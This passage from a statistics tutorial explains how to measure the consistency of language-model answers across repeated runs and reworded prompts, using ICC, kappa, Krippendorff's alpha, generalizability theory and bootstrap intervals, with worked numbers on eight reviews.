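| ICC(1,1) | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| ICC(2,1) | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| ICC(3,1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three forms instead of choosing one in advance. If the values are nearly equal, there is no sign of a systematic shift and the one-way form is valid. If ICC(3,1) is clearly higher than ICC(2,1), they advise reporting both and dropping the one-way form, because it no longer estimates either kind of reliability correctly. This check is useful for hosted models. In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, the three forms were identical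 for every essay topic.

Van der Ben and colleagues used ICC(1,1) to compare repeated random draws of example texts and ICC(2,1) to compare a fixed set of conditions, such as two named models that wrote the explanations. By the same logic, ICC(1,1) suits repeated runs of one prompt, while comparing two particular prompts or model versions calls for a form of ICC that is sensitive to a shift between them.

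### Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

The ICC works only with numerical answers, so it can't be used for nominal ones such as "politics" and "sport". Fleiss' kappa extends chance-corrected agreement for nominal answers to three or more runs. It has the same formula as Cohen's kappa, but it uses the average agreement over all pairs of runs and calculates chance agreement from the answer frequencies pooled across all runs. This pooling treats the runs as interchangeable.

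The three pairs of runs agree on 6/8, 6/8 and 4/8 of the questions, for an average of 0.667. The 24 pooled answers contain two 1s, six 2s, six 3s, six 4s and four 5s. The chance that two answers drawn from this pool match is the sum of the squared shares:

$$p_e = \frac{2^2+6^2+6^2+6^2+4^2}{24^2} = 0.222$$

Fleiss' kappa is therefore (0.667 − 0.222)/(1 − 0.222) = 0.57. The average of the three Cohen's kappas is slightly higher, at 0.59, because Cohen's kappa uses each run's own frequencies.

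Krippendorff's alpha is a more general score. It compares how much the answers to the same question disagree with how much answers drawn at random from the whole pool would disagree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. The nominal version counts any two different answers as 1, while the interval version squares the distance between them, so 1 versus 5 counts 16 times as much as 4 versus 5. Kappa can also be written as $1 - D_o/D_e$.

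| Score | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.333 | 0.778 | 0.57 |
| Nominal alpha | 0.333 | 0.812 | 0.59 |
| Interval alpha | 0.333 | 3.072 | 0.89 |

The observed disagreement is the same in every row because all the disagreements in this data set are exactly one point wide, and one squared is one. The results differ because two random answers from the pool are often two, three or four points apart. The interval measure squares those distances, so the model's one-point disagreements are tiny by comparison. Kappa counts every disagreement equally, whatever its size, so it compares the same observed disagreement with a much lower level of disagreement expected by chance.

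If run C had given Q1, a very negative review, the top rating of 5 instead of 2, Fleiss' kappa would have stayed at 0.57 because the answers already disagreed, but the ICC would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.53.

Interval alpha and the ICC are nearly the same. Alpha is 1 minus the within-question variance divided by the variance of all 24 answers, or 1 − 0.167/1.536. The ICC uses the same formula but divides by 1.667, its estimate of the total variance in the wider population of questions. The gap between the two scores shrinks as the number of questions grows. Both assume equal steps between scale points. An ordinal version of alpha instead derives the distances between points from how often the model uses each answer, and gives 0.90 here.

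With only two possible answers, there are no near misses, so the distinction disappears. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, two runs agree on 82% of questions and chance agreement is 50%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64, the same as the ICC.

Another advantage of alpha is that it allows missing answers, whereas the standard form of Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of answers for every question. If run C refuses Q1, alpha uses the two remaining answers. Interval alpha would then rise from 0.89 to 0.92, because the refusal removes a disagreement.

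Adding runs doesn't automatically raise or lower either coefficient, but it can never raise the total agreement rate. *Rating Roulette* (2025) used Krippendorff's alpha over three runs to measure how consistently models grade texts. Using five runs made no significant difference.

Some tasks let the model attach several labels to one text. For these, *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) turns each label into a yes-or-no answer and calculates Fleiss' kappa across runs for each label. The values for individual labels are worth keeping, because an average can hide low ones. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), where three judges sorted 249 failed pieces of work into six overlapping categories, kappa ranged from 0.551 to 0.880.

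### How reliable is an average of several runs?

A researcher who has paid for three runs may prefer to use the average of the three ratings. Averaging *k* runs leaves the between-question variance alone and divides the noise variance by *k*, so the reliability of the average is

$$\text{ICC}(1,k) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2/k} = \frac{k\,\text{ICC}(1,1)}{1+(k-1)\,\text{ICC}(1,1)}$$

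The right-hand side is the Spearman-Brown formula. For the eight reviews it gives (3 × 0.90)/(1 + 2 × 0.90) = 0.96. If the researcher did three new runs, the new averages should correlate with the old ones at about 0.96.

This number doesn't measure the reliability of a single answer, which is still 0.90. The difference is larger for a noisier model, and almost any model can reach a high ICC(1,k) with enough runs. For example, a single-answer ICC of 0.50 becomes 0.75 with three runs and 0.91 with ten, although the model hasn't become any more consistent.

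Published papers don't always distinguish the reliability of a single run from the reliability of the average over several runs. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, reports ICC(3,k) as a measure of "agreement between runs" and treats values above 0.75 as good reliability. With three runs, an ICC(3,k) of 0.75 corresponds to only 0.50 for a single run. Readers who plan to run the model once would greatly overestimate its consistency if they relied on the 0.75 figure.

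Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska report both kinds in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (2026). They had models repeatedly rate the emotions and other states of callers in call-centre recordings, and only 31 of 213 measures met their criteria. They argue that a measure with unstable single scores can't guide a system that reacts to callers in real time, but may still be useful for studying patterns across many calls afterwards.

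The Spearman-Brown formula can also help in choosing the number of runs. Raising a single-answer ICC of 0.60 to 0.90 takes six runs, since 3.6/4 = 0.90. The right number depends on the task. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that reliably comparing different set-ups of a coding agent took about five runs.

The formula applies to averages, so it doesn't cover nominal answers, which are usually combined by majority vote. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) classified 428 software issue reports in three runs per prompt and model, and used the label that at least two runs produced. It measured consistency across runs with Fleiss' kappa and the share of reports that got the same label in all three runs.

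### Choosing a score

The choice depends on the type of answer and on whether the final use involves one run or an average.

| Answers and intended use | Suitable score | Value for the eight reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal answers | Fleiss' kappa | 0.57 (ignoring the order of the ratings) |
| Numerical ratings, one run per question | ICC(1,1) | 0.90 |
| Numerical ratings, some of them missing | Interval alpha | 0.89 |
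| Numerical ratings averaged over three runs | ICC(1,k) | 0.96 |
| Comparison with studies that report correlations | Mean pairwise correlation | 0.906 |

For ratings on a scale, ICC(1,1) is the best default. It estimates the same thing as the mean pairwise correlation, but it doesn't depend on how the runs are labelled, and it drops if one run's ratings are all shifted up or down or barely vary between items. The mean pairwise correlation is still worth reporting where earlier studies used it.

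Reports should give exact agreement alongside any of these scores, because readers can interpret it without knowing how much the questions differ. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, reports the one-way ICC, the agreement between pairs of runs, and the share of cases in which all three answers were identical. For the eight reviews, those figures would be 0.90, 67% and 50%.

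## How should the score be averaged across questions and prompts?

A correlation between two runs can't be computed for a single question, because it compares how answers rise and fall from one question to the next. Identifying which questions get unstable answers requires a measure computed separately for each question, using only its row of the table.

### Scores for single questions

The simplest measure is the share of answers that match the most common one. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, apply it to reworded prompts, but it works equally well for repeated runs:

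$$C_i = \frac{\max_y n_i(y)}{N_i}$$

Here $n_i(y)$ is the number of times question *i* got answer *y*, and $N_i$ is the number of valid answers to that question. Entropy uses all the answers instead of only the most common one. If $p_y$ is the share of runs that gave answer *y*, the entropy is $-\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y$. It is 0 when every run agrees and 1 bit when the answers split evenly between two options. For numerical ratings, the variance across runs also reflects how far apart the answers are.

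In the data set of eight reviews, four questions got the same rating in all three runs. The other four got one rating twice and a neighbouring rating once.

| | Q2, Q4, Q6, Q8 | Q1, Q3, Q5, Q7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Share of pairs of runs that agree | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Variance across runs | 0 | 0.33 | 0.167 |

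Unlike correlations, these values can be averaged directly over questions. The average share of agreeing pairs is 67%, the same as the exact agreement averaged over pairs of runs, and the average variance is the within-question variance. The square root of that average variance gives the noise in scale points, 0.41. Averaging the eight standard deviations instead gives only 0.29.

The share of the most common answer is too high when there are few runs. If a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", the expected share is 0.75 with three runs and 0.62 with ten, and it approaches 0.50 as the number of runs grows. Entropy is too low when there are few runs, with an expected value of 0.69 bits for three runs when the true value is 1 bit. The share of agreeing pairs has an expected value of 0.50 for any number of runs, which makes it the safer choice for comparing studies.

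A question with fewer than two valid answers has no spread to measure. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the standard deviation of such a question as undefined, not zero, so that a model that refuses to answer doesn't look perfectly stable.

### Pooling topics or scoring them separately

Suppose the first four reviews are about a hotel and the last four are about a restaurant. A researcher can calculate one score over all eight reviews, or calculate a score for each topic and average the two.

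| Score | Hotel (Q1–Q4) | Restaurant (Q5–Q8) | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.906 |
| ICC(1,1) | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Exact agreement | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The two topics have the same scores because every restaurant rating is two points higher than the corresponding hotel rating. Pooling the topics adds that two-point gap to the differences between questions, so the correlation and the ICC rise even though the model's answers have not changed. Kappa rises too, because ratings drawn at random from a more varied pool match less often.

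Pooling questions from topics with different means raises the ICC, even if the within-question variance stays the same. Suppose that inside each topic the between-question variance and the within-question variance are both 0.5, so the ICC is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. If the topic means also differ, with a variance of 1, the pooled between-question variance is 1.5, and the ICC rises to 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5) = 0.75.

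The right choice depends on how the ratings will be compared. Ranking hotels against each other requires the score within that topic, and the pooled score would be far too optimistic. If the model will sort a mixed stream of reviews, differences between topics are part of the task, so pooling is reasonable if the test set has the same mix of topics as the stream. A different mix alone could raise or lower the pooled score.

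*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) compares a model's quality scores for 2,780 journal articles with a human expert's scores. It calculates a separate correlation for each of six health and life science fields, then averages the six. These correlations are with a person's scores rather than between runs, but the same reasoning applies, because differences in average score between fields shouldn't raise the correlation.

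Computing a separate correlation for each topic gives unstable results when topics have only a few questions. An alternative is to subtract each topic's mean within each run, sum the products and squares over all topics, and compute one correlation from the totals. For runs A and B, each of the two topics contributes 2 to the sum of products, 2 to the sum of squares for A, and 2.75 to the sum of squares for B. The correlation is (2 + 2)/√(4 × 5.5) = 0.85, with the differences between topic means removed.

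Pooling can also lower a score if it combines different raters. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models scored answers to 29 questions in 50 trials. The ICC was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Over both models together, only 55.3% of the variance was between questions. The paper attributes the remaining 44.7% to random variation in the judges' output, but because 55.3% is lower than either model's own ICC, the remainder probably also includes lasting differences between the two judges, or between the two answers they scored for each question.

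### Plain averages and Fisher's z

Once there are several correlations, from pairs of runs or from topics, most people simply average them. Statisticians often use Fisher's z transformation instead. It converts each correlation to

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The researcher then averages the z values and converts the average back to a correlation. The two methods can give very different results:

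| | First | Second | Third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Fisher's z | 1.832 | 1.472 | 0.203 | 1.169, which converts back to 0.82 |

Fisher's z transformation stretches the scale near 1. The step from 0.90 to 0.95 is as long in z as the step from 0 to about 0.35, so high correlations pull the average up strongly. When the correlations are close together, Fisher's z and the plain average give similar results. For the three pairs of runs in the eight-review data, Fisher's z gives 0.916 and the plain average gives 0.906.

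People usually use Fisher's z because a correlation from a small sample is slightly too low on average. *Fisher transformation based Confidence Intervals of Correlations in Fixed- and Random-Effects Meta-Analysis* (Welz, Doebler and Pauly, 2020) gives the bias as about −ρ(1 − ρ²)/(2(*n* − 1)) for *n* questions and a true correlation ρ. If the true correlation is 0.90, the bias is about −0.012 with eight questions and −0.0009 with 100.

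Fisher's z replaces this downward bias with an upward one. Gorsuch and Lehmann (2010), in *Correlation Coefficients*, simulated 5,000 samples for each combination of sample size and true correlation. With a true correlation of 0.50 and 20 cases, plain averages were 0.010 too low and z averages 0.012 too high. With 100 cases, the errors were 0.003 and 0.001. They concluded that larger samples seldom need a correction. Silver and Dunlap had earlier found the z method less biased than plain averaging, but Strube, in *Averaging Correlation Coefficients*, showed that the two biases become similar in size as the number of correlations grows. These errors are all far smaller than the gap between 0.68 and 0.82.

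That gap has a different cause. If the model really is consistent to different degrees on the three topics, there is no single true correlation to estimate. The mean of the three correlations is 0.68, while 0.82 is the mean of their Fisher z values, converted back to a correlation. Welz and colleagues explain that the two differ because the conversion is nonlinear, and they recommend a modified conversion that takes account of how much the true correlations vary. In one set of their simulations, the correlations varied moderately around a mean above 0.6, and the standard interval based on Fisher's z contained that mean less than 75% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

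Fisher's z also fails when two runs are identical, which is common at temperature 0. The z value of a correlation of 1 is infinite, so one such pair makes the average 1 whatever the other correlations are. Capping the correlation doesn't fix this, because the average then depends on the cap. If the three correlations are 1, 0.90 and 0.20, a cap of 0.999 gives an average of 0.95 and a cap of 0.9999 gives 0.98.

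For consistency scores, the plain average is a better default than averaging with Fisher's z. It estimates the same ratio of variances as the ICC, its bias is negligible with a few dozen questions, and it works when runs match perfectly. Papers should say which method they used, since both are in use. For example, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used Fisher's z to average correlations between the ratings that 16 models gave to school mathematics lessons.

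### Weights and undefined correlations

All pairs of runs cover the same questions, so their correlations should count equally, but topics may differ in size. Suppose the correlation between runs is 0.90 for a topic with 90 questions and 0.30 for a topic with 10. The unweighted average is 0.60, which describes a typical topic. Weighting by the number of questions gives 0.84, which is closer to the correlation for the topic that a typical question belongs to. Both averages are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

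Weighting each correlation by its estimated precision biases the average upwards. The usual formula for the standard error of a correlation gives smaller errors to higher correlations, so a correlation that is high by chance also gets more weight. Weighting by the number of questions avoids this bias because that number doesn't depend on how high the correlation happens to be.

Splitting the questions into topics also makes undefined correlations more common, because a run is more likely to give the same answer to all of five questions than to all of fifty. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions on ten topics in two runs. Both runs answer "no" to every question on four of the topics, and the correlations on the other six average 0.70. Software that skips undefined correlations reports 0.70 for the model, leaving out the four topics on which the runs agreed perfectly. If only one of the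 two runs is constant on a topic, skipping that topic leaves out disagreement instead.

The report should therefore state how many topics the average includes and give exact agreement over all ten topics. With topic means removed, the single division described above still uses a topic in which only one run is constant. Such a topic adds nothing to the sum of products but increases one sum of squares, which lowers the score. A topic in which both runs are constant adds nothing to any of the sums, so only an agreement measure can include it.

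### Averaging answers before correlating

Averaging the answers across runs before correlating them gives a score for a set of runs rather than a single run, so the result is usually higher, as with ICC(1,k). In the eight-review data, run C correlates at 0.937 with run A and 0.839 with run B, an average of 0.888. Averaging A and B question by question first gives a correlation with C of 0.899.

*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* gives an example of why averaging answers helps. Suppose a model scores four articles five times each, and 3 is the most common score for all of them. The averages are 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6, because some articles occasionally get a 4 and others occasionally get a 2. These averages can put the articles in the right order even though the individual scores barely distinguish them.

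Averaging can also change what the correlation measures. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports on 50 models that answered personality questionnaires. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, and the two answers matched in 70.5% of cases and correlated at 0.550. For another 35 items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the researchers averaged each model's answers before correlating, and the correlation across the 50 models was 0.915. The items differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the two figures are compatible because individual answers can vary a good deal while a model's average stays stable.

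*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs, also at the level of whole models. This means the runs put the 25 models in nearly the same order. These correlations can't be compared with a correlation across questions for one model, which might be far lower for the same answers.

### Repeating a prompt and changing it

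So far, every run has used the same prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing. Test-retest reliability is repeatability with one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability is consistency across prompts with the same meaning but different wording.

High test-retest reliability is little evidence that scores would stay the same if the prompt were reworded. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeating a fixed prompt measures only sampling noise, while anyone who uses the model chooses one phrasing and gets whatever error comes with it. In an earlier pilot for that paper, 20 responses got identical scores on two occasions, but a different wording might have produced a different set of scores that was just as repeatable.

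The variance model needs one more term to cover this. Suppose questions have a variance of 0.6, the noise has a variance of 0.2, and a further 0.2 comes from prompts that favour different questions, so that one wording gives higher ratings to some reviews and another wording to others. Two runs of the same prompt share everything except the noise. Two runs of different prompts share only the differences between questions. The expected correlations are

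$$r_{\text{same prompt}} = \frac{0.6+0.2}{0.6+0.2+0.2} = 0.80 \qquad r_{\text{different prompts}} = \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.2+0.2} = 0.60$$

A researcher with several prompts and several runs of each should average the correlations between runs of the same prompt separately from those between runs of different prompts. An average over all pairs depends on the number of prompts and runs. It would be 0.69 with two prompts and ten runs of each, but 0.61 with ten prompts and two runs of each, because more of the pairs then come from different prompts.

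Differences between prompts are easier to see at temperature 0. For each question, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* measures the standard deviation over ten random seeds with one prompt and, separately, the standard deviation over 30 prompt variants at temperature 0. The variants combine three tones with ten descriptions of a persona.

Kamal and colleagues also used temperature 0. They tested four model families on six sets of questions and, for each kind of prompt change, calculated the share of answers that matched the most common one.

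| Change to the prompt | Average share of the most common answer |
|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.936 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.935 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 |
| Paraphrase | 0.913 |
| Layout and formatting | 0.808 |
| Different option labels | 0.799 |
| Different option order | 0.407 |

Rewording affected consistency much less than changing how the options were presented. Averaging over all the changes would hide this difference, so a separate score for each kind of change is more useful. Consistency was lower for questions about opinions and values (0.787) than for questions with a correct answer (0.849).

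If "agree" moves from position A to position C, a consistent model must change its letter, so the analysis has to convert each letter back into the option it stood for. Without this conversion, part of the drop for option order would be an artefact. The paper's main text describes the conversion for new labels but not for reordered options, so the figure for option order may overstate the drop.

How much the prompt matters also depends on what is being scored. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase and Gonnermann-Müller (2026) divided the variance in creative output among prompts, models and repeated sampling. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality but only 4% in fluency, while repeated sampling accounted for 11% and 34%, respectively.

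### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory extends this approach to any number of sources of error. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests marked by people. The first step is to name what the scores should tell apart, called the object of measurement, and the conditions that could reasonably have been different, called facets. For model ratings, the usual facets are prompts, models and runs. A G-study estimates how much variance each facet contributes. A D-study uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with different numbers of each.

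*How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies the theory to simulated ratings of 120 written requests by learners of English. Three models rate each request on a scale from 0 to 5, using four wordings of the same instructions and five runs of each combination, for a total of 7,200 ratings. The author generated the ratings from variances chosen in advance, so they demonstrate the method and aren't evidence about any real model.

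| Source of variance | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1.089 | 67.5% |
| Prompts (some stricter than others) | 0.053 | 3.3% |
| Models (some stricter than others) | 0.077 | 4.8% |
| Prompts rank requests differently | 0.052 | 3.2% |
| Models rank requests differently | 0.154 | 9.5% |
| Strictness of a prompt depends on the model | 0.009 | 0.5% |
| All three combined | 0.072 | 4.5% |
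| Runs and unexplained error | 0.108 | 6.7% |

If the scores will only rank the requests, differences in strictness don't count as error, as in ICC(3,1). The relative error therefore includes only the terms that change the order. Writing *R* for requests, *P* for prompts, *M* for models and *e* for runs, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{RP}}{n_P}+\frac{\sigma^2_{RM}}{n_M}+\frac{\sigma^2_{RPM}}{n_P n_M}+\frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_P n_M n_R}$$

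where $n_P$ and $n_M$ are the numbers of prompts and models, and $n_R$ is the number of runs of each combination. The generalizability coefficient is the variance of the requests divided by the sum of that variance and the relative error. For one prompt, one model and one run, the error is 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072 + 0.108 = 0.386, and the coefficient is 1.089/(1.089 + 0.386) = 0.74.

If the level of the scores matters, for example because learners need a 3 to pass, differences in strictness also count as error. Adding 0.053 + 0.077 + 0.009 to the relative error gives an absolute error of 0.525. The dependability coefficient, Φ, is then 1.089/(1.089 + 0.525) = 0.67.

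The table of variances also explains why five repeated runs of one prompt and model have a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93 in the same data. All runs of one configuration share the same way of ranking the requests, so the variance terms for that ranking count as signal: (1.089 + 0.052 + 0.154 + 0.072)/1.475 = 0.93. Both figures describe the same ratings, but 0.93 applies to a repeat with the same prompt and model, and the other figure applies to a repeat with a different but equally acceptable prompt and model.

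| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient (Φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Five runs of one configuration raise the relative coefficient only from 0.74 to 0.78, while four ratings from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Even with unlimited runs of one configuration, the coefficient would reach only 1.089/1.367 = 0.80, because repetition can't remove the error specific to that configuration. The advantage of varying prompts and models results from the variances chosen for the simulation. Extra runs would raise the coefficient more in a task where answers are very noisy and wording has little effect.

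The researcher also has to decide whether to treat the models as random draws from a wider population or as a fixed set. With four prompts, three models and one run, treating the models as fixed raises the relative coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98, because the target of measurement is then their shared average judgement, including any quirks. The higher figure is therefore correct only for claims about these three models.

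The estimates are also imprecise because they come from few prompts and models. The 95% interval is 0.016 to 0.996 for the variance between prompts and 0.020 to 4.136 for the variance between models. The tutorial recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* warns that three phrasings are too few for a precise estimate.

A coefficient can also be high when all the prompts and models share an error. The simulated models score long requests higher than human raters do, by 0.23 points per standard deviation of length. None of the reliability figures reveals this bias, because it is common to every configuration and so looks like a real difference between requests. Averaged over four prompts and three models, the scores still correlate at 0.88 with the average human rating.

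### Generalizability studies of real ratings

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, analyzed real ratings. Thirty students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two email replies, and seven models scored the 120 texts. The facets were the models and the writing tasks. The study had no repeated runs, so it doesn't measure sampling noise.

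| Type of text | One fixed task | Generalizing to other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.540 | 0.392 |
| Email replies | 0.651 | 0.289 |

Each coefficient is for a single model scoring a single text. The email replies seem to give the more reliable scores when the task is fixed, but they give the less reliable ones when the aim is to judge how well a student writes such texts in general. Students' relative performance changed a lot from one email task to the other, with a variance of 0.433, compared with 0.345 for lasting differences between students. If the task is fixed, the 0.433 counts as signal and the coefficient is (0.345 + 0.433)/1.195 = 0.651. If tasks can vary, it counts as error and the coefficient is 0.345/1.195 = 0.289. Human raters' coefficients for the email replies also fell, from 0.850 to 0.535. The sample is small and the models date from 2022 to 2024, so the exact values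 matter less than the reversal.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) analysed data in which three models repeatedly judged whether 141 chatbot responses were safe, using five prompt wordings. Differences in strictness between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the error in the average safety score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own and differences between repeated runs each accounted for less than 0.5%.

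These percentages aren't comparable with the simulated ones. Messing studied the error in a single average over all the responses. In that average, differences between responses are a source of error, and the noise of individual runs largely cancels out. Scores that rank individual responses are meant to measure those differences, so noise matters more. The two sets of results still agree on the value of repetition. Moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs of each combination cut it by only 5% more, at 120 times the cost.

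Messing also analysed a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the share of error due to prompt wording depended heavily on which prompts were included. With four prompts, wording explained 2.7% of the error in the average score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its responses were cut off before reaching an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Messing excluded the fifth prompt because it changed the answer format. Researchers should set the rules for including prompts before collecting any answers, since otherwise they could choose the prompts that give the score they prefer.

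## How is a bootstrap confidence interval computed for the score?

The eight reviews gave a mean pairwise correlation of 0.906, but another eight would have given a somewhat different number, even with the same model and prompt. A 95% confidence interval is a range for the true score, which is the score over an unlimited supply of similar questions. The 95% means that if many researchers used this method, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true score.

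The bootstrap finds this range by treating the questions in the study as a sample of all the questions the researcher could have asked. It draws new sets from them and records how much the score varies across these sets. The suitable version for repeated runs is the cluster bootstrap, which keeps each question together with all its answers.

1. Put the answers in a table with one row per question and one column per run.
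2. Draw as many rows as the table has, at random and with replacement. Some questions will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Keep all the runs of every question drawn.
4. Recompute the whole score on the new table, including the correlation for every pair of runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, storing the score each time.
6. Sort the stored scores. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval.

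Suppose the first draw from the eight reviews is Q1, Q3, Q3, Q4, Q5, Q7, Q7 and Q8.

| Question drawn | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Q3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Q4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Q7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Q8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The means are now 3, 3.5 and 3.25. The correlations are 12/√(12 × 14) = 0.926 for A and B, 10/√(12 × 9.5) = 0.937 for A and C, and 9/√(14 × 9.5) = 0.780 for B and C. Their average is 0.881, which is the first stored score. It is lower than 0.906 because Q3 and Q7, where the runs disagree, came up twice, while Q2 and Q6, where they agree, did not come up. The ICC of this resample is 0.85, compared with 0.90 for the original table.

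The other few thousand resamples need a computer, but the bootstrap interval for exact agreement can be calculated by hand. All three pairs of runs agree on four of the reviews, and only one pair in three agrees on the other four, the disputed reviews. Each draw is equally likely to come from either group, so the number of disputed reviews in a resample, *m*, follows the same distribution as the number of heads in eight coin tosses. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 1 and 7. The resample's exact agreement is 1 − (2/3)(*m*/8), so the interval runs from 42% to 92% around an observed value of 67%, which is wide because there are only eight reviews.

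Extra resamples require no further calls to the model, so there is no reason to use only a few. In *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2024) used 1,000, following a textbook that recommends at least 999 for 95% intervals. They asked models to look for security defects in code, sorted the three responses to each file into four categories, and averaged the resulting entropy over files. They then resampled the files to compute the interval. This kind of bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of an average, but it doesn't remove bias in the score itself, such as the downward bias of entropy estimated from only three runs.

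### What each resampling unit estimates

The cluster bootstrap captures the model's randomness even though it keeps the runs fixed. Each question has its own independent noise, so a resample with different questions also has different noise. The spread of the stored scores therefore reflects both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model.

The choice of what to redraw decides which claim the interval supports.

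| Redrawn | Held fixed | Question the interval addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, each with all its runs | Model and prompt | What would the score be on other questions of this kind? |
| Runs | Questions, model and prompt | What would new runs on the same questions give? |
| Prompts | Questions and model | What would the score be with other wordings? |
| Questions, then runs within each question | Model and prompt | The same as the first row, but with the noise counted twice |

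Redrawing single questions assumes that they are independent. If a test has ten passages with five questions on each, answers about the same passage probably resemble each other, so the researcher should redraw whole passages. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Applied Nonparametric Bootstrap with Hierarchical and Correlated Data* gives the general rule that resampling can ignore a level of grouping if the grouping is not thought to make observations within it more alike.

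### Redrawing runs pairs a run with itself

Redrawing runs with replacement looks harmless, but it inflates a consistency score. Two places in the resample can hold copies of the same run, and a run always correlates perfectly with itself. With *R* runs, any two places hold the same run with probability 1/*R*. If the observed mean correlation is $\bar r$, the average resampled score is

$$\frac{1}{R} + \left(1-\frac{1}{R}\right)\bar r$$

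When five runs are resampled with replacement, two draws have a 20% chance of being the same run, which correlates perfectly with itself. If the observed mean correlation between runs is 0.60, the resamples therefore average 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.68, which is too high. The error shrinks with more runs, but with ten runs the average is still 0.64.

With three runs there are only 27 possible draws, so the whole distribution is easy to list.

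| Runs drawn | Number of draws | Resampled score |
|---|---|---|
| Two of B and one of C, or the reverse | 6 | 0.893 |
| A, B and C once each | 6 | 0.906 |
| Two of A and one of C, or the reverse | 6 | 0.958 |
| Two of A and one of B, or the reverse | 6 | 0.962 |
| One run three times | 3 | 1 |

The average is 0.937, and the percentile interval runs from 0.893 to 1, with the observed 0.906 close to its lower end.

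Drawing the same question twice doesn't cause this problem. The question counts double, but each of its answers is still compared with an answer from a different run.

One fix is to leave out the self-pairs. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a paper on methods for brain research, excludes comparisons of a condition with itself when it resamples experimental conditions. For runs A, B and C, leaving out the self-pairs brings the average back to 0.906. But a draw that contains only one run, such as A three times, has no valid pair, and the other draws produce only four different scores, too few for a useful interval.

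The two-level bootstrap has the same fault. It redraws questions and then redraws answers within each question, so two runs can again share a single original answer, which makes the noise look smaller than it is. For the eight reviews, redrawing answers within questions lowers the expected within-question variance from 0.167 to 0.111 and raises the ICC from 0.90 to about 0.93, as the formula above predicts. R Documentation's *Bootstrap ICC values in 2-level data* describes an R function that works in these two stages and is labelled "experimental". Anyone who uses it on repeated runs should compare the centre of the resampled values with the original ICC.

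### Pairs of runs are not separate data

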